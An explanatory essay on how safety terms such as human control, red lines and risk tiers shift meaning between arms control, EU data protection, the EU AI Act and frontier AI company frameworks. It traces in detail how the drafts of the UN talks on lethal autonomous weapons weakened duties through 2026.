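# How safety terms change when they move between regulatory regimes: human-in-the-loop, red lines and risk tiers

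## Four bodies of rules and the safety terms they share

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) share much of their safety vocabulary with other bodies of rules. Diplomats who negotiate over weapons talk about human control, and so do privacy lawyers, product regulators and the companies that build the largest AI models. Red lines and risk tiers also appear in more than one of these settings. The duties attached to these terms can differ greatly between settings, even though the wording hardly changes.

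The demand for human involvement is a good example. Governments meeting in Geneva have spent more than ten years discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and strike a target without a human operator. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A state at war would keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, and ensure that someone can switch a weapon off in time or that it disables itself.

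For a loan applicant, human involvement is a right they can assert against the bank. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) notes that this restriction has many exceptions. But where an exception lets the bank automate its decision, the applicant can usually still ask for a person to step in.

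Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement. Developers of high-risk AI systems must build them so that people can supervise them effectively, and must do this before the systems are used to make decisions about anyone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a company document from 2026, instead describes human review as one of the company's own tools for monitoring a model after launch, along with classifiers and automated detection.

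So a drafter who writes that "a human must be involved" has not yet settled who must do what, or who can complain if nobody does it.

### The four regimes

A regulatory regime is a body of rules with its own purpose, checks, sanctions and duty holders (the people, companies or states that the rules bind). Whom each regime protects, whom it binds and who enforces it are enough to tell these four apart, though a full comparison takes seven questions.

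Arms control and the law of war protect people caught up in armed conflict, above all civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that autonomous weapons aimed at people would also endanger wounded, sick and surrendering fighters. The duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and "not on machines", as the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems put it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty through which 128 states ban or restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Decisions require all 128 to agree, so any one government can block them. Enforcement is mostly left to each state. Some arms control treaties, most notably the Chemical Weapons Convention, provide for inspectors, but the 2025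 draft on autonomous weapons relies on states to investigate their own incidents. Reuters reported in *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) that the November 2026 conference agreed on two more years of talks and left open whether the eventual rules will be legally binding.

Data protection law protects individuals whose personal data an organisation uses. Legislators created it in the 1960s and 1970s in response to automation and computers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Why data protection legislation offers a powerful tool for regulating AI*. It binds "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process the data. The EU's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced differing national rules and is directly binding in every member state. Data protection law is distinctive because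 the protected person can start enforcement. Kaminski and Selbst's *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* describes how an individual can complain to the national data protection authority and, if dissatisfied with its answer, sue it in a national court, which may refer a question of interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

Product safety law works earlier, at the point where goods enter the market. It protects users and anyone else a dangerous product might hurt, and it mainly binds manufacturers. In the EU, a toy or a lift has to meet "essential requirements" before anyone may sell it. The manufacturer shows this through a conformity assessment, a check done by either the manufacturer or an outside organisation, depending on the product. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it across the EU. National market surveillance authorities supervise what happens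 afterwards.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends this framework to AI systems and sorts them by risk. It places most of its duties on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and lighter ones on the deployer, which uses it. Kaminski and Selbst point out that although concern for fundamental rights runs throughout the Act, it gives individuals no right of redress of their own and leaves that to other laws. If a bank scores loan applicants with an AI system, an applicant's claim to human intervention comes from the GDPR, while the AI Act's human oversight requirement is a duty the provider owes to a regulator. Both rules can apply to the same software, and a customer's claim may fail if it invokes the wrong one.

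Frontier AI commitments, the youngest and least settled regime, are promises by developers of the most capable models about how they will manage severe risks. They are meant to protect the public at large from disasters, so nobody in particular holds a claim under them. A company safety framework sets out how a developer assesses those risks, what safeguards it applies and when it will hold a model back. In May 2024, twenty leading companies promised to take steps like these in the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Since then, California and New York have passed laws on the subject, and the EU now has a code of practice that developers may sign to show how they meet the AI Act.

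*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine such texts, a mix of laws, proposals and promises, and finds the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. The laws apply above a measured threshold. California's law covers developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

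The texts differ more on who does the checking. Many require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. On outside evaluation, developers in California and New York need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, while the bill that Illinois approved in 2026 makes such evaluation compulsory. Companies still hold much of the control themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that several senior executives review the safety argument for a training run and that each be able to veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则*, 2026). On paper, this is a stronger human check than a loan applicant gets, but the executives work for the company whose training run they would be stopping.

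### What the three terms ordinarily mean

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the system cannot complete an action or a decision until a person acts, as when a payment waits for a clerk's approval. People also use the phrase more loosely. Verfassungsblog defines it as a process in which human involvement is important but not the exclusive part. Under that definition, a clerk who only watches payments go through and can stop one would also count, though engineers call that arrangement human-on-the-loop. The difference matters to a drafter because the loose definition is easy to satisfy. Even a person who approves everything the software suggests is, in some sense, involved.

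A red line is a limit that someone declares nobody may cross, with or without a stated consequence. When a union calls a pay cut a red line, it may be planning to strike or it may be bargaining, and listeners cannot tell which from the phrase alone.

Risk tiers are classes that group products, systems or models by how dangerous they are, with duties attached to each class. The tiers have a practical effect only if a threshold separates them and the duties differ from tier to tier.

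Even the same phrase can serve different purposes in different regimes. Data protection law gives people a right to ask for "human intervention". In the GGE on LAWS draft, it is a safeguard designed into the weapon, whose mission parameters must not change significantly without it. OpenAI uses the phrase to measure danger. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention".

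### Why drafters reuse words

Safety terms move between fields partly because familiar words need less explanation. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It named the ideal form a "safety case", a term that other safety-critical industries use for a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. An engineer from aviation or nuclear power would immediately understand what that requires. OpenAI also conceded that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, and described them as an aspiration. Readers who see only the term will probably assume more rigour than OpenAI claims.

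Similar wording can also appear in two texts without anyone having borrowed it. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, described Microsoft's draft code as an attempt to ensure that humans keep "meaningful control" over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The phrase closely resembles "meaningful human control", a demand made about weapons since 2013, but the words are ordinary English and come here from a journalist's summary. Showing that wording was taken from another text would require the drafting record (the drafts, amendments, statements and reports behind the final wording).

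Borrowing also saves work. EU legislators built the core of the AI Act on conformity assessments, the CE mark and market surveillance authorities, all of which the EU already had. CSIS traces the computing thresholds in most US state bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which EU negotiators also used as a benchmark. The EU set its threshold for the heaviest duties at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, so it covers more models than California's does. An earlier version of New York's bill used criteria similar to those in a California bill vetoed in 2024, and the final version adopted the criterion in California's 2025 law.

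CSIS attributes much of this convergence to experts who were involved in policymaking in both California and the EU. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported the vetoed California bill and soon afterwards chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor had commissioned. Because so few experts and companies were involved, similar wording in California and the EU is unsurprising and does not show that either copied the other.

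One document that satisfies two laws costs a company less than two documents. OpenAI wrote its framework to meet both California's law and the EU code, and it uses "systemic" for both what California calls catastrophic risk and what the EU calls systemic risk. California's term covers harms starting at around 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, whereas the EU's also covers harms such as violations of fundamental rights. The shared word makes the framework easier to read, but anyone checking compliance has to separate the two meanings.

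In diplomacy, the strongest motive for reusing terms is probably the need for agreement. When 128 governments must all consent, a phrase they have already accepted is very useful. The expert group on autonomous weapons had a mandate to build on its own earlier conclusions and take account of the CCW's existing protocols, as its chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained in a session the United Nations transcribed as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Delegates also hold each other to old wording. At a consultation before the 2026 sessions, some objected that "previously agreed language" on predictability, traceability and reliability had dropped out of the draft, and they wanted it back, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. New words are correspondingly hard to agree on. At the November 2026 conference, some countries refused to "negotiate"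 an instrument but were willing to "elaborate" one, as AFP reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

States can agree on a phrase and still dispute what it requires. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted by consensus a final report that includes a requirement of human judgement and control. Before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said for the record that these words set no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct human control over a weapon. A few days later, Austria's delegate told the United Nations meeting that the same report should become the basis for negotiating a new protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable".

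## How to tell which duties a term carried and which it lost

Turkey and Austria could both accept the words "human judgement and control" because those words settle very little by themselves. Most of what a safety term requires sits in the sentences around it, in neighbouring articles and in the institutions that enforce them. A drafter who wants to know what a borrowed term has brought along therefore has to compare whole provisions and read the drafts in between. The work has five steps:

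1. Test whether the drafters borrowed the term at all.
2. Put seven questions to the source text.
3. Read the drafts of the new text in sequence, and note each deletion, each "must" that became "should" and each change of duty holder.
4. Put the same seven questions to the new text.
5. Sort each difference: the duty is lost, weakened, moved to someone else, replaced by an equivalent, or added.

The best evidence that a term was borrowed is an express citation, either in the text or by a drafter speaking on the record. Matching wording is the next best evidence, and unusual wording counts for more. Two drafters are unlikely to come up with "the minimum number absolutely necessary" independently, whereas "human control" could occur to anybody. Shared drafters show only that there was an opportunity to borrow. Dates can only rule borrowing out. For example, French law restricted automated decisions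 about people in 1978, so data protection lawyers did not get the idea from a weapons debate that took off in 2013. If none of this evidence shows borrowing, the comparison may still be worth making, but nobody should call the differences losses, because a rule can lose only duties it inherited.

The same seven questions apply to both texts: whom the rule binds, whom it protects, what triggers the duty, what the duty holder must do, what proof they must give, who checks, and what follows a breach. A striking phrase usually covers only what the duty holder must do. The requirements for proof and checking tend to appear later, often in a paragraph on reports, so a drafter who copies the phrase can leave them out by accident.

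Deciding whether a duty was lost, weakened or replaced takes more judgement than finding the differences between the texts. Before calling a duty lost, one has to search the whole new text, since the duty may have moved to another party. A duty that goes from "must" to "should" is normally weaker, even if the other words stay the same. People are most likely to disagree about whether a new duty is equivalent to the one it replaced. A factory that swaps a monthly inspection for a permanent sensor may protect its workers better than before, or the sensor may miss what an inspector would have noticed. Whoever claims equivalence should say what the old duty achieved and show that the new one achieves it too.

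### What each kind of evidence can prove

The adopted text ranks first as evidence because it shows what the parties accepted and is the only version that can bind anyone, though it cannot show what they dropped before adoption or why.

Official drafts show what wording was under consideration on a given date, so a series of them shows when a duty disappeared. For the autonomous weapons talks, Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions from November 2024 to September 2025. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the later working drafts of 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, the draft reports of 7 July and 3 September 2026, and the final report. A draft does not prove agreement. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, called his working draft "my best guess" in a speech published by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands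 as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

Recorded statements rank third. They show how a delegation understood a wording and sometimes why the wording changed, although one delegation's understanding does not commit the others. The form of the record also matters, because the UN makes its online meeting transcripts by speech recognition, and each carries a notice that it is not an official record. In the transcript of 3 September 2026, "para" repeatedly appears as "power". In another, the chair presents "a requirement of controlling human judgment", where he almost certainly said "control and human judgment". The transcribed wording makes human judgment the thing to be controlled. A third transcript, of Turkey's statement, no longer matches its audio, which someone has cut from over three hours to nine minutes. Turkey asked for its statement to appear in writing on the treaty's website and the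 chair agreed, so the written version is the one to cite.

Even a good record is incomplete. Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, reports that the chair handed out revised passages one night during the March 2026 session, and UNODA's list has no entry for them. Delegates also held two evening consultations that week without civil society present. Since the hardest bargaining often happens in such meetings, a point's absence from the record is weak evidence that nobody raised it. Accounts by campaigners and journalists can fill some of the gaps, but their writers choose what to report, and many want a particular outcome.

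A leaked draft, if genuine, shows that a wording existed, but often not who wrote it or whether anyone with authority had accepted it. Participants' memoirs rank last because people write them years later, with reputations to protect. They can reveal motives and personal contacts that no document contains, but they are most useful as a guide to which documents to look for.

### The cluster munitions clause

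A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. Submunitions that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states concluded in Dublin in 2008, forbids its parties from ever using, making, keeping or transferring these weapons. In the text the United Nations published, Article 3 still allows a party to keep or acquire a limited number to develop countermeasures, or to develop and teach techniques for detecting, clearing and destroying cluster munitions. The quantity of submunitions may not exceed "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Two paragraphs later, the article requires a party that uses this allowance to tell the UN Secretary-General by 30 April each year how it has used the munitions and plans to use them, and to give their type, quantity and lot numbers.

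Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The draft made an exception "solely for the purposes of training and the development of countermeasures", limited to "the minimum quantity necessary". States would have to destroy any weapons kept under this exception once they no longer needed them for those purposes.

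Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that In den Bosch told observers on 28 January 2026 that the paragraph derived from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. This is a campaigner's account of an online meeting, but the dates and the wording are consistent with it.

The December draft's wording may instead come from a draft CCW protocol on cluster munitions, which the United Nations (2011) circulated but states never adopted. It allowed parties to keep a limited number, which "should be the minimum necessary", "for the exclusive purpose" of similar training and countermeasures. This text is slightly closer to the December draft than the treaty is, because it expressly restricts the purposes and lacks the word "absolutely". The drafters may have had both texts. If they worked from the 2011 version, "absolutely" had been dropped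 fourteen years earlier. The chair's explanation still makes the treaty the more likely source, so the comparison below uses the treaty.

| Question | Cluster munitions treaty, Article 3 | Autonomous weapons draft, December 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | States that joined the treaty | States, in a text of undecided legal status | Weakened, unless the text became a treaty |
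| Whom does it protect? | Civilians above all | Civilians and combatants under the law of war | Little change |
| What triggers the limits? | Having a munition that fits a technical definition | Having an autonomous weapon that nobody can use lawfully | Weakened |
| What must the state do? | Keep the minimum "absolutely necessary", for listed techniques or countermeasures; transfer only to another party | Keep the minimum "necessary", for training and countermeasures; destroy it after use | Partly weakened, partly added |
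| What proof must it give? | A detailed yearly report | None | Lost |
| Who checks? | The report goes to the UN Secretary-General | Nobody outside the state | Lost |
| What follows a breach? | No penalty in the article | No penalty in the clause | No change |

According to Acheson, one participant in the January meeting objected that the paragraph borrowed some of the treaty's language but left out its reporting and transparency obligations. The critics were right about reporting, since nothing elsewhere in the December draft makes up for the omission. The draft would have required states to have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law of war, but it would not have required them to disclose their stockpiles.

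The December draft also added an express duty, absent from Article 3, to destroy autonomous weapons kept for training once the training was over. But it did not specify what kind of training was allowed. The treaty lets a party train people to find, clear and destroy cluster munitions, while the draft's wording could cover training soldiers to fire the weapon. The draft also set no limit on who could receive retained weapons, whereas the treaty lets a party transfer retained munitions only to another party.

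The change of trigger is probably the most serious weakening, and it is easy to overlook because it lies outside the borrowed words. The treaty defines a cluster munition by physical features such as the number and weight of its submunitions, so an outsider can check whether a given shell counts. The December clause applied to weapons "that cannot be used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of war). Before any limit on keeping a weapon applied, a state would have had to conclude that its own weapon was unlawful, which few states would volunteer. Some participants in January saw a related problem in that the treaty bans a set of weapons and then exempts a few, whereas this text implied that states may keep weapons the law of war already forbids.

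In August 2026 the ICRC still counted paragraph 34 of the July draft among the prohibitions that states had to preserve, but In den Bosch deleted it on 3 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implies a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Austria's delegate said the paragraph had covered manufacturing "and other issues", which ties it to the December clause but does not establish that it still contained the exception for training. Confirming that would require the wording of the July draft.

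A critic's list of losses would not have helped here. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists several things that the final report dropped, including ethical considerations and every reference to design and development, but its list leaves out the paragraph on manufacturing and stockpiling.

### Two ways to misread the comparison

People who compare a new rule with an old one tend to remember the old one as stricter than it was. The cluster munitions treaty, for example, has a reputation for strictness that its own publicity encourages. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Basic Background Information* (2026) states that the prohibition has no exceptions, "only exclusions". That remark concerns which munitions the definition covers, and the allowance for training appears a few lines later. Anyone who quoted the remark alone would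 overstate how strict the treaty is.

States were even less strict in practice. Human Rights Watch (2011) told a meeting of the treaty's members that Belgium, France and Spain had each decided to keep more than 10,000 submunitions, and that the parties still had to work out what "minimum number absolutely necessary" meant. This evidence suggests that "absolutely" had restrained states rather little, at least in the early years, so losing the word mattered less than it appears from the text alone. The reports mattered more. Only a handful of states had filed them by then, but they gave campaigners figures they could use to embarrass governments, which the December draft would not have provided.

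Even careful readers can mistake their interpretation of a term for its wording. In its August paper, the ICRC asks states to restore a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, and cites the December draft as one that had it. The wording in that draft is "military objects". The ICRC's interpretation is reasonable, but a comparison should start from the draft's actual wording.

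Wording can also change without weakening a duty. When the chair revised the text in December 2025, he replaced "death" with "loss of life", which presumably changed nobody's obligations. He also deleted a mention of AI models from the passage on bias. Acheson reports that the chair wanted states to consider bias in other systems as well, so the deletion would widen the duty rather than narrow it.

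The word "must" can mislead readers in the same way. It appears in several paragraphs of the text that states adopted in September 2026, and a reader might count each use as a new obligation. Before the adoption, Turkey declared that it understood every "must" as restating obligations a state already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, so under that reading the text gives it no new duties from that treaty. Other states may disagree with Turkey's reading.

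Sometimes a single word changes the task, as with the November conference's switch from "negotiate" to "elaborate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) attributes the switch to Russia's refusal to accept "negotiate". The seven questions are a decent test for such cases. The duty has changed if the new word alters the answer to any of them, and very likely has not if all seven answers stay the same.

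### Whether meaning can travel with the words

This procedure finds only the duties written in a text. Comparative lawyers, who call borrowed rules "legal transplants", have long disputed whether the same words keep their meaning in a new setting. Michele Graziadei credits Alan Watson's book *Legal Transplants* (1974) with making the theme a major subject of their field, and describes the controversy that Pierre Legrand later provoked over whether transplants are possible at all. To see where the main positions differ, suppose states had copied the entire cluster munitions article, including the yearly report, into a treaty on autonomous weapons.

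Watson would have expected the copy to work. He held that law ordinarily develops by borrowing, and much of his evidence came from Roman law, which European countries adopted centuries later in societies quite unlike Rome. He granted that a rule changes when it moves to another legal system. But on his account, the first place to look for a missing duty is in what the drafters chose to copy. The real clause fits this account well, because the drafters dropped the reporting duty. It can't be used to test the rival views, though, because nobody ever had to apply it.

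Otto Kahn-Freund, a German-born labour lawyer in Britain, was more cautious. In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974) he compared some rules to a carburettor, which a mechanic can fit to another engine, and others to a kidney, which the new body may reject. He gave most weight to how closely a rule depends on who holds power in its home country. Rules about individual employment, for example, transfer more easily than rules about strikes and collective bargaining. On this view, the yearly report would keep its force only if some institution read it and the major military powers tolerated it. Duties of proof and checking should therefore be the first to fail when a term enters a regime without a strong regulator.

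Legrand (1997) argued in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* that a rule consists of its words and the meaning a legal culture gives them, and that only the words can cross a border. On this view, even a strong regulator could not keep the rule intact. Defence officials would read "minimum necessary" through their own habits of secrecy and military need, which would make it a different rule. Legrand's disagreement with Watson is partly about how to define a rule. His prediction is also hard to test, because almost any difference in practice will seem to confirm it. It would be undermined if officials in two regimes, working separately from the same words, kept reaching the same answers.

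Gunther Teubner thought the transplant metaphor was wrong. His *Legal Irritants* (1998) examined how a European directive on consumer contracts brought the continental idea of "good faith" into British law. He argued that a foreign rule irritates its new surroundings, setting off changes that nobody planned, and that its own meaning shifts as a result. In the imagined treaty, defence ministries would reorganise how they classify and count weapons so that they could fill in the report, and "autonomous weapon" might come to mean whatever the forms allowed them to count. A case supports Teubner if the borrowed term led the new regime to create something, such as an office, a technical standard or a new kind of job, and the term's meaning changed as a result.

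## Human control over weapons

The clause on keeping autonomous weapons for training probably had a single source. The phrase at the centre of the same talks, "human judgement and control", seems to combine two older phrases. The US military wrote about judgment and meant to keep the option of autonomous weapons, while a British campaign group wrote about control because it wanted a ban.

### "Appropriate" judgment and "meaningful" control

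In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires the department to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the 2023 revision kept that wording. It defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it sets conditions for building them rather than banning them. Developers must test the weapons realistically, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The department writes these rules, applies them to itself and can waive the senior reviews in urgent cases.

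The term "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The United States told the expert group in 2018 that no fixed level of judgment suits every situation, and that judgment over the use of force is not the same as manual control of a weapon. The U.S. government's *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a later statement to the group, described the main issue as reliance, because a commander can rely on a weapon to choose and attack targets. On that view, a commander with good reason to trust a weapon may have exercised enough judgment before launching it.

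Richard Moyes, who heads the British disarmament organisation Article 36, coined "meaningful human control" in 2013. He demanded this control "over individual attacks". This meant that the operator needed adequate information about the context and had to start the attack with a positive action, and that the people who planned and carried it out had to remain accountable. The researcher Heather Roff, who later developed the idea with Moyes, recounts its history in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

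The phrase "individual attacks" is the important difference between Moyes's formula and the directive. Suppose a drone patrols a front line for a week and destroys forty trucks. Under the directive, a commander who understood the drone and set its limits before launch may well have exercised an appropriate level of judgment over all forty strikes. Under Moyes's formula, someone must first determine how many attacks there were, and then show that a person controlled each of them.

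Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, worked the idea out for diplomats. They began with two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control either. From these they drew four requirements:

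- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the goal, the technology and the setting
- timely human action, with a chance to intervene
- accountability

The requirements cover three periods. Before a war, designers and buyers have to build control into the weapon, and armies have to train people to use it. During the war, a commander has to weigh what she expects the weapon to do at a particular place and time against the risk of unwanted results. Afterwards, an identifiable person has to answer for what happened.

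The strictest requirement applies during the fighting. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. Roff and Moyes inferred that a human must make a legal judgement about each attack, at the lowest level of command where such judgement applies. A general's order for a whole campaign would not be enough, and a weapon that had finished one attack could not begin another until a person ordered it to. They admitted that the law does not settle how far apart the targets can be, or how long the shooting can last, within a single attack. A state could therefore call the drone's week-long patrol one attack. Roff and Moyes wanted to require human control partly to stop states from stretching the word "attack" in this way.

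In her essay, written just after a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, Roff complained that almost everyone had misunderstood meaningful human control. She argued that it consists of processes and rules, and never meant that a person must pull each trigger. Nobody physically controls an arrow once it has left the bow, or a nuclear missile after launch. She also found it unhelpful to describe a person as "in", "on" or "overseeing" a loop. Preferring weapons with a human at the button can mean choosing an unguided mortar over a more accurate autonomous system, even though the mortar may kill more civilians.

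Roff is right not to define control by trigger pulls, since one attack can involve many shots. But "processes and rules" understates what she and Moyes asked for in 2016. Their paper required a new human order for each attack. Almost any army could produce a manual and call it a process, but far fewer could show that they meet this requirement.

CERL's essay also contains Roff's report that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept", designed to get states to the negotiating table. A colleague's memory of a private remark is weak evidence of motive on its own, but Roff and Moyes said much the same publicly in their joint paper, explaining that the details remained open "so as to foster conversation and agreement". The word "meaningful" was a placeholder for a definition that states were supposed to negotiate.

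In a briefing for diplomats in December 2016, Roff argued that the American phrase and the campaigners' phrase mean essentially the same thing, because both rest on legal duties that only people can bear. The argument is convincing about responsibility, but it leaves out the unit to which each phrase applies. The American phrase refers to "the use of force", which can cover a week of strikes, while the campaigners' phrase refers to "individual attacks", which at least requires someone to count them.

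Human control means something narrower when governments discuss nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, both affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This amounts to keeping a human in the loop, but only for the decision itself. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which plausibly covers the early-warning systems that detect incoming missiles. Under the Lima statement, a leader who ordered a launch because a machine had wrongly reported an attack would still have complied. Neither government promised to prove its compliance, and nobody is responsible for checking it.

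### From a prohibition to a list of measures

In the same month, the expert group's chair, In den Bosch, circulated a revised draft on autonomous weapons that included a prohibition on systems without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. "Context-appropriate" is closer to the Pentagon's "appropriate" than to Moyes's "meaningful". *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), from Reaching Critical Will, describes states still arguing about what the term meant in September 2025. Campaigners noticed the change of adjective too, and UNODA lists a side event at the final session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

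By December 2025 the human-control clause was no longer a prohibition. In the GGE on LAWS text of that month, context-appropriate judgement and control "is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful, and states "should" ensure it through five measures. Under a prohibition, critics could accuse a state of having a particular weapon that lacked adequate control, but under this wording they have to argue about whether the state's measures were good enough.

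None of these drafts could have required a human in the loop, because they apply to weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. A weapon that needs a person's approval before it strikes falls outside them. The human control in the text is therefore control over weapons that strike without that approval.

Under the five measures, humans would therefore exercise most of their control before launch. Besides the limits on targets, area and duration, states would restrict how many engagements a weapon can undertake by itself and keep it inside a defined perimeter. A human would have to assess the legal obligations. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. A human on the loop would be optional, because a state could give the weapon a mechanism to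 destroy or disable itself instead of ensuring that someone can deactivate it in time.

States had already accepted the limits on target types, duration and scope in the group's 2023 report, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) records. The cap on engagements comes closest to Moyes's original demand, but a state could meet it by setting the cap at one, which would be something like his rule, or at five hundred.

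The versions compare as follows.

| Version | Human control | Other relevant wording |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Prohibition on systems without context-appropriate control and judgement, according to Digital Watch | Weapon and technology form an "integrated combination" |
| May 2025 | "Context-appropriate" judgement and control, still disputed in September | Use limited to military objectives by nature, according to the ICRC |
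| December 2025 | "Is needed"; states "should" ensure it through five measures | Use limited to "military objects"; nothing on predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability |
| July 2026 | Requirement kept, with four measures | No limit to military objectives by nature; predictability and the three related terms included |
| 3 September 2026 | Reworded as a compromise | Paragraph on manufacturing and stockpiling deleted |
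| Final report, September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" required | Predictability and the three related terms gone, according to Human Rights Watch |

Limiting these weapons to military objectives by nature would have excluded some of the hardest cases. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, and they usually stay that way. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon launched while the soldiers were aboard might hit the bus after they had left.

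The ICRC also finds this limit in the May 2025 draft. If that draft did say "by nature", the December wording, "military objects", had already loosened the limit before the July draft dropped it. Neither the chair's summary of the final report nor Human Rights Watch's mentions it.

### The last two days of bargaining

On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, In den Bosch presented another revision. Several delegations said that they could live with it but that further cuts would be hard to accept. According to the United Nations transcript, Switzerland called it a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that more deletions would jeopardize the whole package. More deletions followed, and Austria later complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

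Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. It says the final version drops references to design and development, narrows the applicable law from international law to international humanitarian law, and leaves out ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Statements by the chair and delegates support some of these claims but complicate others.

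There is good evidence that predictability and the three related terms were deleted. The deletion is strange because the terms had already disappeared once, from the December 2025 text, and observers who spoke to the chair in January wanted some of them back. By July they had returned, in a paragraph that the ICRC considered essential for enforcing the ban on indiscriminate attacks. At the final session, one delegation welcomed their "introduction" as though they were new, according to a United Nations transcript. Another asked states to preserve the "prerequisites regarding reliability, predictability and traceability", according to a separate United Nations transcript. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain concepts in the draft as agreed legal terms. He kept those concepts, apparently including these four terms, and added explanations. If Human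 Rights Watch is right, the four terms were deleted again within two days.

This is a loss compared with July but no change from December. The final report is clearly weaker than the campaigners' original idea, since the 2016 paper had made predictability, reliability and transparency the first condition of human control. Part of the function survives. The chair told a preparatory meeting later in September that the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. An army might meet that requirement through testing and training even if nobody can explain why the weapon picked one truck over another. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards what the system did, is harder to replace because investigators need it when something has gone wrong.

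The change in the applicable law is probably a little smaller than Human Rights Watch suggests. The December draft tied human control to "international law, in particular IHL". In the UN transcript of the September summary, the chair referred to "international law applicable in armed conflict". This phrase also appears in the CCW's preamble, and the chair had said on 3 September that he was aligning a neighbouring paragraph with the preamble because all the parties had already agreed to it. Some lawyers would say the phrase includes human rights law, which continues to apply during a war, while others treat it as another name for humanitarian law. Either way, it does not cover police or border forces that use such weapons in peacetime, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary.

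The December draft required states to take the prohibitions and measures into account in "the design, development, and use" of these weapons. Without the references to design and development, little explicit wording still covers the first of Roff and Moyes's three periods. This duty seems weakened rather than lost, since the final report still contains legal reviews and the chair described safeguards at various stages of a weapon's life.

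In December, the measure on chains of command ended with a brief call for "due regard" for ethical considerations. An officer could have satisfied that in almost any way, so its removal probably matters less in practice than the loss of traceability.

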